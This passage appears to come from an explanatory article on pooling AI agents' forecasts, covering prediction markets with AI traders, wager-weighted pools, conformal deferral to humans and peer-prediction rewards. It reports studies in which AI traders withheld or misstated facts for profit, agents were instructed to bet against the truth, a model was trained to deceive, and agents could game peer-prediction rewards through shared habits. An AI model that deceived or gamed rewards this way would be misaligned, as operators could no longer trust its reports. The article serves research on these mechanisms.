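Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076, slightly better than the median of expert human forecasters, which scored 0.1110 (lower is better), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The outcomes were already known when the system ran, so its searches could turn up the answers. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked such information, and dropping suspect results barely changed the scores. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price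 0.1111, again not enough of a difference to show which was more accurate.

AI forecasters have done less well in live tournaments. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of professional forecasters in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals scored higher every time, although one of the differences was within the margin of error. As of May 2026, professionals were still ahead of individual bots on the platform's continuing leaderboard.

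### Shared and separate sources in practice

A study of the 2026 football World Cup comes close to the case of three agents reading one bug report. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off. All four models chose the same result as most likely in 92% of matches.

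None of the models beat the betting market's Brier score of 0.469; Claude came closest, at 0.471. These scores add up the squared errors for win, draw and loss, so a forecast of one third for each would score 0.667. On the logarithmic score, Grok and Claude were very slightly ahead of the market. The best models and the market therefore seem to have been about equally accurate.

The models' probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were largely restating the market price. Even Gemini's forecasts were close to the market's, though only 12% of them mentioned it. When the models did disagree, the teams were almost evenly matched, so the disagreement was not evidence of private knowledge. Ding and colleagues didn't score a pool of the four models, but averaging forecasts this similar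 would gain little. An operator who treated the four matching picks as independent confirmations would be badly overconfident.

A less accurate forecast can improve a better one, but only if it adds enough new information to make up for its errors. Alur and colleagues tested an AI system on 1,610 questions drawn from 322 actively traded markets. The system did worse than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 compared with 0.111, but a mixture with about one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market scored 0.106, better than either. On an easier set of 76 market questions, the market scored 0.097, while the system scored 0.085 without seeing the price and 0.075 with it. Mixing the price into that second forecast made it slightly worse, at 0.079, probably because the system had already taken the price into account.

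Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. On 113 Metaculus questions, the best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Their scale gives 0 points for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions and gave no margins of error, so the exact mix may not be the best one for new questions.

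### Learning the weights

An operator with a record of past forecasts can use it to fit the weights. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could match the strongest one in their group, using 70 forecasters from ForecastBench arranged in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair matched the strongest forecaster when their forecasts were combined in a linear pool with learned weights.

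This is less useful than it sounds, because Peng and colleagues used the test results to identify the successful pairs among about 70 in each group. An operator wouldn't know in advance which pair to pick. With learned weights, 28.1% of all 1,121 pairs matched or beat the strongest forecaster, compared with 6.2% with a plain average. The weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also raise or lower the forecasts overall, which plain averaging can't do, but Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models doesn't generally account for the gains. Adding models helped little. The number of successful groups rose from 11 with pairs to 12 with three models, then fell back to 11 with four or five.

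Douven fitted weights for 15 models without search access to 160 older questions, then tested them on 94 newer ones whose outcomes couldn't have been in the models' training data. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than always forecasting 50%. The logarithmic pool, which averages log-odds, did worse still, as expected when confident forecasts are often wrong. Murphy, whose agents could search, found that averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities, so which method is better seems to depend on how good the forecasts are.

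Logistic regression, which adds up the models' forecasts with learned weights and converts the sum into a probability, scored 0.241. Douven attributes the improvement to diversity, because models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights and more accurate models did not. But always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is barely worse, so much of the improvement may come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. That can't explain all of it, because the regression gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one in 63% of pairs, whereas the plain average did no better than chance.

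Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the pooled estimate falls when one of them raises its own. With only 160 questions to fit them on, some of these weights may reflect chance. An operator with a short record would do better to take a plain average and fit only the correction d.

### Deciding when to act

A pooled probability does not settle whether to act on it or ask a person. *From Debate to Decision* proposes *conformal social choice*, which sets the threshold for this decision using questions with known answers.

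In the tests, three language models debated multiple-choice questions and each gave a probability for every option. The system averaged these with equal weights to get a pooled probability for each option. Suppose an operator has 99 past questions and accepts a 5% risk of leaving out the correct answer. For each question, the operator computes one minus the pooled probability of the correct answer, then sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. If that value is 0.80, the system keeps every option on a new question that has a pooled probability of at least 1 − 0.80, or 20%.

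- If one option remains, the system acts on it.
- If several remain, it defers to a person and passes on the shortlist.
- If none remains, it sends the whole question for review.

For example, if the pooled probabilities for four suspected causes of a crash are 85%, 9%, 4% and 2%, the system acts on the most likely cause. If they are 65%, 22%, 8% and 5%, it asks a person to choose between the two most likely.

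The set of remaining options is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time. This is because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of landing in the first 95. The agents don't need to be calibrated or independent, but the sets become larger if their probabilities are poor.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all questions, so the system may be right less often than that when it acts. Suppose it acts on half of all questions and is wrong on 10% of those, and keeps every option for the other half. The sets still contain the correct answer 95% of the time. For the same reason, the guarantee may not hold for a particular subject. It also no longer applies if new questions differ in kind from the old ones. It covers a debate with a fixed number of rounds, but not a system that stops as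 soon as one option remains.

On 4,158 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, the three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. The method kept more than one option in 81.9% of these cases, so a person would have seen them, but it also did so in 31.9% of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. When the system stopped as soon as the set contained a single option, it acted on 98% of maths questions, 53% of engineering questions and 6% of law questions. The sets for law questions still contained almost seven of the ten options on average.

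A much simpler rule is to act only if the top pooled probability is at least 95% and otherwise refer the question to a person. This rule caught 79.4% of the unanimous mistakes, but it also referred 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers. An operator who only wants to catch mistakes could use it. The conformal method is worth the extra work if the operator needs its guarantee, or if reviewers would benefit from a list of plausible answers.

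## Prediction markets with AI traders

An opinion pool takes all the agents' estimates at once, whereas in a prediction market the agents trade in turn, and each can see how earlier trades moved the price before making its own. In principle, this lets a market, unlike any pool, treat three agents with separate evidence differently from three that have all read the same bug report.

### Contracts, prices and the market maker

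Suppose a company wants to know whether a code change will break its login page. It opens a market in a contract that pays $1 if the page breaks and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that puts the chance of the page breaking at 70% should be willing to buy the contract for less than 70 cents and sell it for more. If the price settles at 70 cents, the company can read that as a 70% chance of a break.

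The automated market maker that Hanson designed is called the *logarithmic market scoring rule* (LMSR). The operator's software takes the other side of every trade. It sells "yes" contracts, which pay if the page breaks, and "no" contracts, which pay if it doesn't. If traders hold y yes contracts and n no contracts, the price of a yes contract is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where the operator chooses b. The total that traders have paid in depends on the cost function

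C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each trader pays the difference between C after its trade and C before it.

With b = 100 and no contracts sold, the price is 0.50. To move it to 0.70, an agent must buy 100 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 84.7 yes contracts. They cost 100 × ln(0.5/0.3) = $51.1, or about 60 cents each, because the price rises as the agent buys. If the page breaks, the contracts pay $84.7 and the agent gains $33.6. If it doesn't, the agent loses the $51.1.

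These two amounts are changes in the logarithmic score, multiplied by b. If the page breaks, moving the forecast from 50% to 70% lowers the penalty from 0.693 to 0.357, an improvement of 0.336. If the page doesn't break, the same move raises the penalty by 0.511, from 0.693 to 1.204. The market therefore pays each trader for how much its trade improves on the previous price.

Because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, an agent that trades once maximizes its expected profit by moving the price to its own estimate. An agent whose estimate is 70% expects a profit of $8.2 if it stops at 0.70, $6.1 if it stops at 0.60, and $5.4 if it goes on to 0.80. An agent that will trade again may have reasons not to move the price all the way to its estimate.

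If a second agent moves the price from 0.70 to 0.90 and the page breaks, it gains $25.1. Together the two agents gain $58.8, the same as one agent would gain by moving the price from 0.50 to 0.90. Because the total depends only on the opening and closing prices, the operator can lose at most 100 × ln 2 = $69.3, however many agents trade. This loss is what it pays for the traders' information. A larger b raises the limit in proportion, but also makes it more expensive for one agent to move the price. At b = 1,000, the move from 0.50 to 0.70 costs $511.

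If the three agents each found a separate piece of evidence strong enough to move an estimate from 50% to 70%, the first moves the price to 0.70. The second adds its own evidence to that price and moves it to 0.84, and the third moves it to 0.93, which is the right combined estimate. If all three have instead read the same bug report, the second and third have nothing to add and the price correctly stays at 0.70. This works only if each agent can tell whether the evidence behind the price is the same as its own.

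### How wealth weights the traders

In these examples every agent could afford the trade it wanted, so the final price was the last trader's estimate. An agent with a limited budget may be unable to move the price all the way to its estimate. At b = 100, an agent with $20 can push the price from 0.50 only to 0.59, while one with $100 can reach 0.82 and one with $200 can reach 0.93. If agents keep their winnings from one question to the next, those with good records gain influence over the price.

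In a simpler kind of betting, each agent's estimate is weighted by how much money it has. Suppose two agents have $100 each and split all of it between yes and no in proportion to their beliefs. The winning side shares the whole pot. One agent gives the event an 80% chance and the other 40%, so $120 of the $200 is on yes and the implied price is 0.60, the average of the two estimates. If the event happens, each dollar on yes returns $1.67. The first agent now has $133 and the second has $67, so the first agent's estimate counts twice as much as the second's on the next question.

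Bayes' rule would make the same adjustment, because the first agent had rated the event twice as likely. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, show that a related scheme with reinvested winnings reproduces Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how well they predicted past outcomes. An operator could compute such weights from the agents' records without running a market. Wealth is also a crude weight, since an agent that earned its wealth on maths questions keeps its influence on law questions.

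An *artificial prediction market* uses betting as a machine-learning method. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes early designs in which each agent consisted of a budget and a simple betting function. During training, the agents bet on examples with known answers, and their budgets grew or shrank with their accuracy.

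Chakravorti and colleagues built on earlier prediction markets with artificial traders to forecast whether published findings would replicate. Each trader was an agent based on one of 402 past replication studies, not a language model, and it bought contracts when a new paper resembled that study in features such as its statistics and its authors' records. In 2023, the team ran LMSR markets on 30 new claims, with the agents trading alone and alongside human researchers. They report that markets including humans generally did as well as or better than agent-only markets, except in marketing and education.

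The published prices are less encouraging. The artificial market ended above 0.50 on all 30 claims, so it predicted that every claim would replicate and was right about the 17 that did. The mixed markets were right on 16 but had a slightly smaller average error, about 0.45 compared with 0.47. Both errors are close to the 0.50 that a fixed price of 0.50 would have produced.

### When trading can reveal private information

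Even traders with unlimited money and perfect reasoning can fail to combine what they know. Suppose a login page works only if the browser code and the server use the same date format, and each is equally likely to use either of two formats. One agent has read the browser code and another the server code. Together they know whether the page will break, but each alone puts the chance at 50%, whichever format it found. If the price opens at 0.50, neither has a reason to trade, so the price never moves.

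In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky worked out which contracts avoid this deadlock. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) restates his condition, calling a contract *separable* if no combination of prior beliefs and price makes every trader's estimate always equal the price while the contract's value remains unsettled. The date-format contract fails this test. A contract that pays only if three separate checks all pass is separable, because an agent that finds a failed check knows the contract is worthless and will sell.

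Ostrovsky proved that if a contract is separable and the traders' combined information determines its true value, the price converges to that value. This holds for any opening price and in any Nash equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies where no trader can gain by changing only their own. The theorem allows unlimited rounds of trading and assumes perfectly rational traders, so experiments are needed to find out whether it applies to language models.

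### Three traders and four levels of difficulty

Galanis had groups of three language models trade a contract on whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three yes/no facts, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million. Each had a 50% chance of being true, and the traders knew how the facts determined the answer. All four versions of the contract were separable. The table shows the prices ideal traders would set one after another, and how the median market performed.

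| Level | Contract pays if | Each trader sees | Actual facts | Ideal prices | Median probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are true | Its own fact | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | All three are true | Its own fact | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | All three are true | Its own fact | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
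| Very hard | Exactly two are true | The other two facts | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

At the hard level, the first trader knows only that its own fact is true, so it sets the price to 0.25. The second trader can infer that the first trader's fact is true, because otherwise the first trader would have set the price to 0. The second trader's own fact is also true, so it raises the price to 0.50, and the third trader completes the inference.

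The very hard level requires the third trader to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that facts 2 and 3 are true, so the contract pays only if fact 1 is false, and it sets the price to 0.50. It would have chosen 0 if facts 2 and 3 were both false, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is true. The second trader sees that facts 1 and 3 are true and also leaves the price at 0.50. If fact 3 were false, the second trader would have known that fact 2 was true and moved the price to 0 or 1. The third trader, who sees that facts 1 and 2 are true, can therefore conclude that fact 3 is also true and the contract is worthless. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models could describe the puzzle when asked, but Galanis found no sign that any of them recognised it in the market.

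The main experiment, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with b = 100. It used eight models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in twelve teams. Eight of the teams were three copies of one model. Each trader had £1,000 and traded once, twice or three times in a fixed order.

The medians make the markets look more accurate than they were. Even at the easy level, where the second trader has everything it needs, 31.5% of markets ended more than 0.1 away from the truth. Across all 1,772 markets, the final price had an average squared error of 0.266, worse than the 0.25 that would result from leaving every price at 0.50. Much of this error came from a minority of markets that ended near the wrong extreme. The traders' large budgets made such mistakes easy, since £1,000 is enough to move the price from 0.50 to 0.99998. The prompts listed the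 effects of sample trades, and even one of these, buying a quarter of the contracts the trader could afford, would move the price from 0.50 to about 0.94. Some extreme prices may therefore reflect clumsy trading rather than faulty inference.

Two features of the design also limit what the results at each level can show. At the medium level, the third trader's own fact determines the answer, so it can set the right price without learning anything from the others. Each level also used only one set of facts, so traders that tended to buy yes regardless of the facts could appear to reason well when the answer was yes. The weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 at both the hard level, where the right price was 1, and the very hard level, where it was 0. Galanis therefore attributes their apparent success at the hard level to noisy trading.

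### What didn't help the traders

Galanis let traders post public comments in some markets, told some traders to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round, and varied the length from three rounds to nine. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects of comments and moderate effects of length, but for the profit instructions it could rule out only large average effects. Another 1,728 markets, in which the traders first read a summary of the earlier findings, were no more accurate.

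Under Ostrovsky's theorem, comments and strategic instructions shouldn't matter because rational traders would get the price right anyway. These traders often got it wrong, so the theorem can't explain why comments failed to help. At the hard level, three honest comments would have been enough to answer the question. But the traders were competing for profit, and an AI judge found that they withheld or misstated their facts more often at the three harder levels than at the easy one.

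The comments also suggest that strategic instructions made no difference because the traders didn't plan ahead. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and traders became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market had nine rounds and round 6 was nobody's last turn. The first two traders showed little or no such change on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest.

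The traders lost £46 each on average, whereas ideal traders would have gained £25 each at the operator's expense. More capable models made higher profits. Teams of these models had fewer disastrous markets, but their median market was no more accurate.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

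| Teams | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most capable teams, January | 66.0% | 86.8% | 43.8% | 22.2% |
| Newer models, April | 80.6% | 100% | 51.4% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better at every level except the hardest. At that level, 66.0% of their markets ended close to 0.50, compared with 37.6% for all the January teams, and 10.4% ended near the wrong extreme, compared with 30.3%. A price near 0.50 is much less harmful than a confident mistake, but it gives the operator no information. Galanis compares the results with experiments in which people rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about one another, though no human group traded in these markets. More capable models released since April may do better.

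### Ten copies of one small model

Galanis gave the traders different facts, which the market could combine. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B all had the same information. The copies traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and chose between one right and one wrong answer. Each market had three rounds, and the agents carried their winnings from one question to the next over 50 questions.

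Each agent reported an answer and a confidence level, and a fixed rule set how much the agent traded. If its confidence exceeded the price of its chosen answer, the agent spent a share of its money equal to the difference. For example, an agent with $100 and 95% confidence would spend $45 at a price of 0.50, which moves the price to 0.68. A second agent with the same budget and confidence would then spend about $27 and move the price to 0.76. Agreement therefore raises the price even if the second agent has no new evidence, whereas an ideal trader would not trade once the price matched its own estimate.

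The agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the formula for effective votes. Llama agents that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59, which means most of the correlation came from the model rather than from watching the price. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, below the 70.2% scored by a single agent.

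Begin and colleagues' main figure for ten agents is 67.6%, which they describe in the text as the accuracy of a market with only honest agents but list in a table as the result for nine honest agents and one hostile one. Their other results for ten honest agents are 68.0% and 70.4%. All of these have margins of error of about three to six percentage points, so the data support the claim that the market was no better than one agent, but not the claim that it was worse.

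Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between the agents to preference training. The table compares models before and after direct preference optimisation, one form of this training.

| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

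The correlation between copies rose each time. The Princeton result is the hardest to interpret, because that model was barely better than guessing before training, and random guesses are uncorrelated. Accuracy also rose, by about ten points in the 70B model, so the training may still have been worthwhile.

Part of the rise in correlation may only mean that the models answered more consistently. Lowering Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 also raised the correlation between copies, from 0.54 to 0.85, while accuracy stayed about the same. Begin and colleagues compared copies of the same model before and after training, so their experiment doesn't show whether preference training also makes models from different companies err together. Agents from four model families had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for agents running the same model, but all four had already been instruction-tuned.

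Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The market's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The market against debate

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the honest agents with hostile ones instructed to identify the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a two-round debate in which the hostile agents argued for the wrong answer.

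| Honest and hostile agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market did better than debate when most agents were hostile, but worse when at least half were honest. Begin and colleagues attribute the market's advantage under a hostile majority to the LMSR, which makes it increasingly expensive to overturn a confident price. The market may also have benefited from letting agents carry their winnings from one question to the next. An agent that bets against the truth tends to lose money, so its influence shrinks over the 50 questions, while the debate kept no record of who had been right. A debate that ended in a vote weighted by past accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

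The hostile agents also did not reliably reverse the honest agents' answers. The error correlation between the two groups was −0.33, but it would have been about −0.70 with reliable reversal.

In another test, the hostile agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65, and a market with one honest agent and nine hostile ones scored 75.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves. However, the rule used the answer key to decide when the hostile agents would skip a bet, which helps explain how the market could do better than an honest agent alone. A real adversary would have to rely on its own fallible judgement.

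All of these results come from yes/no-style choices, and mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Models with 70 billion parameters appeared only in the training comparison. The agents reported confidence of 90% to 100% regardless of their accuracy. Because the rule converted confidence into money, better-calibrated agents might have produced quite different prices.

### Wagers as weights

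Luo and colleagues propose a method that keeps the betting but drops the trading. Each agent submits one probability and one wager, and the wagers serve as weights in an opinion pool. It works as follows:

1. Each agent i reports a probability and a wager wᵢ, without seeing the other reports.
2. The operator averages the probabilities, weighted by the wagers.
3. Once the outcome is known, the operator gives each agent a score sᵢ based on the Brier score, with higher scores for better forecasts.
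4. The operator computes a benchmark mᵢ for each agent, which is the wager-weighted average of the other agents' scores.
5. Each agent receives wᵢ × (sᵢ − mᵢ − c × wᵢ), where c is a positive number that the operator chooses.

An agent's probability affects only its own score, so it does best to report its true estimate, whatever the others do. The last term penalizes large wagers. If an agent expects to beat its benchmark by A, its best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative.

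Suppose c is 0.1. An agent that expects to beat the others by 0.12 should wager 0.6, for an expected payment of 0.036. Doubling the wager would reduce the expected payment to zero. A second agent that expects an advantage of 0.04 should wager 0.2, and a third that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing. If the first agent reports 90% and the second reports 60%, the pooled estimate is (0.6 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%)/0.8 = 82.5%.

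Without the last term, an agent would wager either nothing or as much as it could, as in the older mechanism that Luo and colleagues adapt. Adding the term means the operator may have to put in money. The operator's maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it can lower that maximum by raising c.

The experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as agents. Luo and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to choose its wagers. The network takes the model's internal state on a question as input and uses past payments to learn when the model is likely to beat the others. Someone who rents a model through an online service usually can't see that internal state, so they would need another way to choose wagers.

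The table shows the share of correct answers. In the PubMedQA test, four copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant abstract. In the other tests, four different models answered without extra information.

| Method | PubMedQA | MedMCQA (medicine) | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
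| Plain average | 71.7% | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Weights from each model's confidence | 79.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Wagers | 87.0% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Weights learned centrally | 87.8% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| Best single model | 87.6% (with the abstract) | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |

Wagers beat the plain average on every test. The comparison does not include a separate majority vote, which Luo and colleagues group with averaging because both give every agent equal weight. The gain is largest on PubMedQA, where the wagers almost always let the informed copy decide. With four different models, wagers beat the best single model only on MedMCQA.

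A synthetic forecasting test shows why confidence can be a bad weight. The one agent that received evidence often became less certain, because the evidence showed that the outcome was close to random, so weights based on confidence favoured the uninformed agents. Luo and colleagues measured each pooled forecast's error as the amount of probability that would have to move between outcomes to match the correct forecast. With four agents, the error was 8.7 percentage points for wagers, 33.0 for the plain average and 44.0 for confidence weights. With twelve agents, the error for wagers rose to 24.0, probably because the eleven uninformed agents each still wagered a little.

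In these experiments, the models reported the probabilities they computed, and the wager networks learned to maximise payments. No agent tried misreporting its probabilities, so the claim that honest reporting earns the highest payment depends on the proof, which assumes that each agent acts alone and aims only to maximise its payment. An agent whose owner profits from the final decision might accept a loss on its wager to get more weight in that decision.

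### When a market adds something to a pool

An operator that runs all its own agents can directly read their estimates and the evidence behind them. At Galanis's hard level, it could get the answer by asking the three traders for their facts, while the median market reached only 0.73. Asking for evidence would also give the answer at the very hard level, where the market failed, and to the date-format question, where even ideal traders might never move the price.

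A market is more useful if the operator can get only numbers from the agents. Each trader at the hard level starts with an estimate of 25%, so an average, a median or a logarithmic pool gives 25% although the true answer is yes. Adding the agents' shifts from the shared prior of one in eight, which is appropriate when their evidence is separate, gives about 64%. The median market did better than all of these methods because some traders worked out what earlier trades implied. But neither experiment compared a market with a pool of the same agents' actual estimates. In Galanis's experiment, the models' own starting estimates may have differed from the ideal 25%, and Begin and colleagues compared their market with a single agent and a debate.

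Luo and colleagues' results are the closest to such a test, and they favour central control. Centrally learned weights did slightly better than wagers in all four columns of the table. When Luo and colleagues also calibrated each model's probabilities, wagers did about as well as learned weights on MedMCQA and better on MMLU, but a single operator can calibrate probabilities without any betting.

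The case for a market is stronger when the agents have different owners. Robinhood, a share-trading platform, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. These owners have no reason to share their evidence for free, but a market lets them profit by trading on it. A market also pays only for improvements to the price. If an operator paid ten agents separately for accurate forecasts, it would pay ten times for the same fact. Under the LMSR, the first agent to trade on the fact takes the profit, and the operator's total loss stays within its limit. Trading can also continue as new evidence arrives, and an agent with nothing to add can stay out.

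Markets and wagers can pay out only once the outcome is known. The company will soon learn whether its login page broke, but it may never learn whether the new design was worth the effort.

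## Rewarding truthful answers when no answer key exists

When no outcome will settle a question, such as whether a new design was worth the effort, a reward scheme has to compare each answer with someone else's opinion. That opinion can be another agent's report, a later forecast or a person's eventual judgement. Relying on other language models' opinions is risky, because agents that share a mistake will confirm one another's reports.

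### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005. It pays an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report.

Suppose two agents judge whether the design was worth the effort. Both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, each agent's impression is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If one agent has a favourable impression, the other does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The operator treats a report of "worth it" as a 68% forecast that the other agent will say the same, and a report of "not worth it" as a 32% forecast. It scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. If the other agent reports honestly, an agent with a favourable impression expects a Brier penalty of 0.22 for reporting it and 0.35 for reporting the opposite.

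Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is saying "worth it" about every design. If both agents do this, each gets a penalty of (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, less than half the honest penalty, and neither has to look at the design. An agent that switches its answer while the other doesn't gets 0.46. The operator also has to know the 68% in advance, which means knowing what the agents believe before they see anything.

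Later schemes remove the reward for empty answers by paying for information instead of agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, called the expert, to estimate how likely one agent's answer is before and after reading another's. The agent whose answer the expert read, the source, earns

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

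With natural logarithms, honest agents in the example earn 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5) = 0.066 on average. Agents that always say "worth it" earn nothing, because an expert that knows their habit already expects the answer. But two agents that always report the opposite of what they think also earn 0.066, because their reports predict each other as well as honest reports do.

Agents can get a much larger reward by sharing a superficial habit than by answering honestly. Suppose half of all designs come with a long description, and both agents call a design worthwhile whenever the description is long. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, and the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, ten times the reward for honesty. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a larger reward than honesty, but in their model each agent has only one private answer to report or distort, so the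 proof doesn't cover agents that base their reports on something else, such as length. Agents with the same training may share many such habits. The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues show that a large, varied pool of agents and experts can make up for differences in belief, but that doesn't help if the whole pool shares an error.

### Peer prediction with language models

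Qiu and colleagues tested their scheme on 37,079 questions with known answers, using the answers only to check the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

A small expert was often better than a large one. The table shows how well answers' scores correlate with their correctness, both under peer prediction and when a model of the same size grades the answers directly.

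| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on what the source tells it because it can't work out the answer itself, which widens the difference between helpful and misleading sources. The pattern doesn't always hold. In a separate test, one copy of a model answered honestly and another had instructions to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and the best result came from an expert larger than the agents. In the table, peer prediction with a 7-billion-parameter expert gave wrong answers higher average scores than right ones, so an operator with a capable judge should have it judge the answers.

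The scheme also did worst on the kinds of question where an operator most needs it. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in maths, where answer keys are common, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive agents in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception brought a higher reward than honesty once two of the four agents were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still brought the higher reward when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Agents that honestly make the same mistake could cause the same failure, because the reward depends only on their answers.

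### The Bayesian truth serum

The economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004. The operator doesn't need to know the agents' starting beliefs, because each agent submits both an answer and a prediction of how many agents will give each answer. An agent that gives answer k earns

ln(actual share of k / predicted share of k),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of all the agents' predictions. Answers that are more common than the agents predicted therefore earn a positive amount. A further payment, at most zero, penalises an agent for predicting the shares badly.

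Suppose a large group of agents is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 'Yes' gets 65% of the answers, but the agents predicted 75% on average. A yes answer earns ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14 and a no answer earns ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34. An agent that predicted 65% loses nothing on its prediction, while one that predicted 75% loses 0.025.

Agents do best by answering honestly because agents with different opinions make different predictions. An agent that thinks the answer is "no" treats its own opinion as evidence that "no" is fairly common. It expects agents that disagree to underestimate how common "no" is, so it expects "no" to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes that the group is large, that all agents start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that their opinions are independent once that distribution is fixed.

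In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy turned the same idea into a voting rule. The *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer whose actual share of votes most exceeds its predicted share. In this example, almost two thirds of the agents said "yes", but the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

To see why this can work, suppose the agents know that 90% of them say yes when a famous city really is the capital and 65% say yes when it isn't. They don't know which case applies, so each predicts that the share of yes answers will be between 65% and 90%. Agents that say yes might predict 78% and the others 70%, for an average of 75%. The actual share is 65%, which is below every prediction, so the city must not be the capital. The agents need to know how common the mistake is, but not the answer itself.

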